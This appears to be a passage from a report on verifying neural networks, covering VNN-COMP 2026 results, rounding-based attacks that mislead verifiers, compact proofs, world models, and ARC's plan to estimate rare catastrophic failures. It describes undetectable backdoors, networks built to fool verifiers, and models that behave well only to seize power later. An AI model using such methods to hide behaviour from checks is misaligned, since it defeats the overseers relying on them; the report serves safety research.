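Using straight lines as bounds instead of intervals often reduces the number of splits. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and leaves 1, which is the exact maximum of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

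The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods like these can make "stupid mistakes" when their bounds are too wide, but that they work well in practice.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools did on 3,618 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on a GPU. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Some of its results:

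| Networks | Weights | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's numerical code gets the right label | 418 proved and 662 refuted, of 1,080 |
| Power-grid predictors | 4,000–680,000 | Predictions break physical limits by no more than a stated amount | 62 proved and 6 refuted, of 69 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Shifting every pixel by up to 1/255 leaves the label unchanged | 123 proved, of 200 |
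| Image classifier for 200 classes | 3.6 million | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged | 139 proved and 38 refuted, of 200 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 input values leave the label unchanged | 18 proved, of 18 |

The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the larger vision transformer, but it mostly uses ReLU and sums, while transformers use more complicated operations. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the organisers of the transformer problems had removed the ones a simple method could solve. Even so, these transformers have only two or three layers and label about 60% of images correctly. OPEN-1B has more than 20,000 times as many weights as they do.

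Networks can also be hard to verify even when developers trained them for it. In one example, two image classifiers had gone through certified training. The smaller one labelled 83.5% of images correctly and was proven robust to pixel changes of up to 2/255 on 66.0%. The wider one labelled 85.4% correctly but was proven robust on only 60.3%, and the verifier α,β-CROWN reached no answer within 1,000 seconds on 14% of images.

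The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Its developers had Claude write it over two months. This suggests that AI can build verifiers as well as write proofs, but it also makes checking the verifiers more important. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can catch a false claim that none exists only if another tool finds one. A tool named ACT, tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. ACT may be better at these problems, but the proposers had removed most of those with counterexamples that a standard attack could find, so a false claim of proof would probably have gone unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

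All the properties in the table are relations between numbers. The problems closest to language concern a tiny classifier whose inputs are sentences that a separate language model has converted to numbers. Researchers paraphrased each sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and asked for a proof about every point in the box. The proof covers the classifier but not the language model, and a new paraphrase might fall outside the box. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) report in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that people still rely mainly on probing and testing for language models themselves. They propose relating transformers to weighted automata, an older kind of mathematical machine for which verification methods already exist.

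### The gap between weights and the deployed model

Verifiers usually bound what a network would compute without rounding. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed that such a bound can fail when the network is actually run. They built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested.

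The three-digit machine from the start of this report shows how. One neuron computes n = (1230 + 4 + 4) − 1230, and a second computes ReLU(1 − n). Without rounding, n is 8 and the second neuron is off. A machine that adds the two 4s first gets n = 10, so the second neuron is still off. A machine that adds from the left gets n = 0, so the second neuron is on. An attacker can connect any behaviour to that neuron, and a verifier that ignores rounding will prove that it never switches on.

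The competition had a milder version of this problem. Its organisers ran each counterexample on one fixed version of the software, and had to create a special category for counterexamples that only just failed to violate the property on that version. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no rule can settle such borderline cases for every implementation.

Compiling or compressing weights for use can also change a model's behaviour, so a proof about the weights may not hold for the model that runs, just as a proof about source code may not hold for the compiled program. For example, Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that one of the networks they wrote computes distances in mazes exactly in 32-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic it goes wrong from step 684.

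### Compact proofs

A general-purpose verifier makes no use of what a particular network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding the algorithm in a network's weights makes proofs about the network shorter. Reverse engineering that algorithm is called mechanistic interpretability. The researchers trained 151 copies of a tiny transformer, each with a different seed, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the copies were right on 99.92% of inputs.

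All the copies had learned much the same method. A transformer's attention sets how much each item in the input counts, and here it gave each whole number about 3.4 times the weight of the next lower one. The network then copied the numbers to its output in proportion to those weights. If the input is 30, 29, 29 and 29, the 30 gets a weight of 3.4 and each 29 gets 1. The 30 then has about 53% of the total weight, slightly more than the three 29s combined, so it wins.

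Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain program computes a valid lower bound on accuracy from any weights with this architecture. The second is a run of that program on one copy's weights, which gives a bound for that copy that depends on its training seed.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it tries all 16.8 million inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
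| The separation of attention from copying | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the way attention ranks numbers | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation is incomplete. Some short proofs with a cruder treatment of the parts it leaves out guaranteed only 0.0003% accuracy.

Gross and colleagues identify the leftover parts, which look like noise, as the main obstacle for larger models. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5, and 100 unexplained terms can each shift that lead by 0.01 either way. If their signs are unrelated, the shifts usually add up to about 0.1, which is too small to change the answer. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which every term reduces the lead and the total is 1. Each additional layer adds more of these terms, so it can become impossible to prove that the model is right even when it still answers correctly.

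Later work has used the method partly to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites two follow-up papers, notes that an accurate explanation gives a tighter bound and a simple one gives a shorter proof, so researchers can measure both qualities without relying on their own judgement. This is useful for interpretability, but it falls short of a proof about a model that people use.

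### World models

Better verifiers would still prove things only about a network's outputs, but most harm happens outside the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a formula that defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

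For a delivery drone, the world model might include any wind up to 20 metres per second, and the specification might require the drone to stay 5 metres away from people. The guarantee would cover every wind in the model but not a gust of 25 metres per second. McCarthy made the same distinction with his airport program.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argues that nobody can build good enough world models for the dangers that matter most. His example is proving that a DNA sequence is harmless. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may act for years. The model would also need data about the body, and a map of about a millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson adds that verified software has not made physical systems safe. Engineers proved properties of the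 software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in such missions.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that with a world model, someone who doubts that a system is safe has to be convinced instead that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent that effort working out directly what could go wrong.

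Defenders reply that the model need not be complete. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the detail it needs depends on the specification, and it can overstate what might happen where the facts are uncertain. A machine that refuses a fixed list of pathogens needs no model of the human body. This is a good answer for narrow requirements, and Dickson's examples don't count against those. But it doesn't help with broad requirements, because a fixed list leaves out new pathogens. Dickson also objects that, in practice, even for narrow requirements, a customer with a valid proof about a machine's design still has to establish that the physical machine has that design. This is the faithful-run problem applied to hardware instead of weights.

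### Extracting a program from the network

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose deploying an ordinary program instead of the neural network. Developers would train a network to discover how to do something, have AI turn what it learned into a program, and prove that the program meets a specification. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compares this to having an expert who has invented a way to fly a rocket write it down as code instead of flying the rocket. The network is then the untrusted producer, and a proof checker of about 300 lines determines whether the program is accepted.

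Tegmark reports that AI systems can now prove 96% of a set of existing programs correct, up from 68% a year earlier. They wrote both a program and a valid proof from a specification alone in 82% of cases in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Claude's proofs about 123 compiled libraries are stronger evidence that this half of the plan works, because people already use those libraries.

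Getting a program that does what the network does is harder. The checker has to compare the program with something. If it uses the network, someone still has to analyse the weights. If it uses a specification that people wrote, the method fails for tasks they can't specify, such as recognising a cat in a photograph. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that explicit software will not match machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so some risky networks will remain in use. In response, Tegmark conjectures that AI systems will be able to turn a growing share of what they know into code as they become more intelligent.

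Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that giving people only tools keeps them safe, because anyone can turn a capable tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and automatically carrying out its answer. Proofs about the tool's code would not prevent this.

Dickson predicted that AI would speed up proving, but not modelling or specification, in time to matter. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this. The proofs about libraries show how fast proving has advanced, but in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), world models that a machine can both learn and verify are still a vision. The paper cites partial results, such as learned models with a measurable error, as signs that the vision is feasible. Tegmark's group is working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal, which is a large piece of ordinary software with a clear purpose,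 the kind of task on which formal methods have always done best.

### Watching the structure form

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to explain a model's weights while training produces them. It plans to record each piece of structure as training adds it, and to use that record to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate. If a model fails on one in a billion inputs, a million tests have a 99.9% chance of finding no failures, so ARC wants an estimate that doesn't depend on seeing one.

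ARC's reason for watching training comes from cryptography. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Some efficient procedure can rewrite any program, including a neural network, so that it behaves exactly as before, but no efficient analysis of the new version reveals more than its inputs and outputs.
2. A model's weights could be the result of such rewriting.
3. Inputs and outputs alone don't reveal failures that are too rare to appear in tests.
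4. So no efficient method that sees only finished weights can find such failures in every model.
5. Someone who watches the training run can record the structure before anything hides it.
6. So a method that has to work in the worst case should watch the training run.

Step 1 is a little too strong. Most cryptographers believe that a weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. It guarantees only that if two programs of equal size always give the same outputs, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart. This is still a concern for anyone who hopes to read a model's reasoning from its weights, because quite different reasoning could produce the same outputs.

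Step 2 concerns only what is possible, and there is no evidence that ordinary gradient descent hides structure in this way. A dishonest developer might hide it deliberately, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed with undetectable backdoors for some simple models. Those backdoors also count against step 5, because the attacker hides them in the random numbers before training begins. Watching the run therefore helps only if the observer also knows that those numbers were truly random.

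ARC hasn't settled what a record of structure should look like. One of its researchers discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a seed completely determines AlphaZero's weights. But running that program means repeating the training, which is also why a deterministic run doesn't explain its own result. The researcher suggests that a useful record might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run. ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

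### Estimates without sampling

ARC calls its estimates mechanistic, meaning that they must not rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC's example is estimating the share of whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) that have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. The number 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it has an odd number of prime factors.

Suppose we check 1,000 of these numbers and find 530 even and 470 odd. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 53%, because it assumes that the rest look like the sample. A mechanistic estimate starts from a reason to expect half of the numbers to be even, and treats each number as giving no information about the others. The sample has 30 more even numbers than the expected 500, which raises the estimate for all billion numbers only to 50.000003%. The true share is extremely close to half, so the mechanistic estimate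 is far better here.

It depends on two assumptions. Mathematicians have proved the first, that the split is even in the long run. According to ARC, the second, that the numbers behave as if they were unrelated, would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. But if someone had secretly chosen a billion numbers with mostly even counts, the mechanistic estimate would stay near 50%, while sampling would quickly reveal the difference. ARC responds that any such departure has a reason, and that the estimator should receive this reason as advice. For a trained network, the advice would be the record of structure from training.

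ARC conjectures that for every architecture, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. ARC has an algorithm that achieves this for multilayer perceptrons, the kind of plain network used in this report's small examples. The algorithm estimates the network's average output over normally distributed inputs by computing each layer's mean, spread and further statistics from those of the layer before. For a single neuron ReLU(x), where x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, calculus gives an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

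Random weights contain no learned structure, so this result tests the estimator without the advice. The more important test is on trained networks. Paul Christiano announced his return as ARC's executive director in the 2026 post *Returning to ARC*. In a discussion of the post, he wrote that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks. He would consider it a huge milestone to explain the models in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of very small trained networks. One of these has 432 weights and finds the second-largest number in a list.

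### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on this plan at ARC until January 2025 and left sceptical of it. He worries mainly about facts that a model simply picks up from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because "Obama" followed it in the training text, and nothing inside the model explains it further. An explanation has to take some such facts as given. But if it can also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as a given fact about the data, it won't reveal when a model behaves well only to gain power later.

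He also expected the search for explanations to waste effort. A model may learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could end up rediscovering gravity and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety. A model's success also often depends on things outside it, such as a search engine or the people it talks to, which can't be explained from its weights.

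Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's view had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything about a network's own computation, with an explanation about as large as the network, so it no longer has to choose which parts to explain. The only facts it would accept without explanation are facts about the data, preferably simple ones such as "Obama follows Barack." The claim "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favors simple facts would select something else.

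This position is clearer and bolder than the one Matolcsi criticised. It settles where to draw the line by requiring an explanation of the whole computation, which ARC can't yet give even for a few hundred weights. Christiano accepts that the change moves the difficulty to the earlier steps, but he sees this as an advantage because ARC should find out sooner if the plan fails.

### Comparison with proof-carrying code

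ARC's plan resembles proof-carrying code in that both create the evidence along with the program, while the information needed for it is still available. A packet filter's author knows why the filter never reads past the end of a packet, and can write that down far more easily than someone else could work it out from the machine code. ARC hopes that training can produce an explanation in the same way, using an amount of compute comparable to that of the training itself.

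A mechanistic estimate is much weaker evidence than a proof, however. The kernel rejects any invalid proof, however clever its author, and a valid proof covers every packet. An estimate rests on assumptions that may be false, and no simple check can identify the false ones. But ARC's approach avoids the difficulty that limits compact proofs. A proof has to assume that 100 unexplained terms of 0.01 add up to 1, while an estimate may treat them as unrelated and arrive at 0.1. This is more realistic for accidental noise, but dangerous if the terms are related in a way that nobody has noticed.

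The kernel also has a precise safety policy, whereas ARC has no formula for deception and doesn't expect its estimator to report that a model is "trying" to do anything. Christiano would instead estimate how likely it is that something would look terribly wrong to people investigating an incident. The estimate should rise when a model begins to act against people, whatever its reasons. People could in principle measure this, unlike deception, which is undefined, but it would miss a takeover hidden so well that an investigation would find nothing. ARC's separate idea of detecting when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons doesn't yet have a precise mathematical statement.

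Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems far better than people make its researchers unnecessary. Those goals include automatically finding explanations of trained models and using them to answer questions that sampling can't. He thinks it very likely that every computation has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding one is about as easy as training the network. He still considers the work worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
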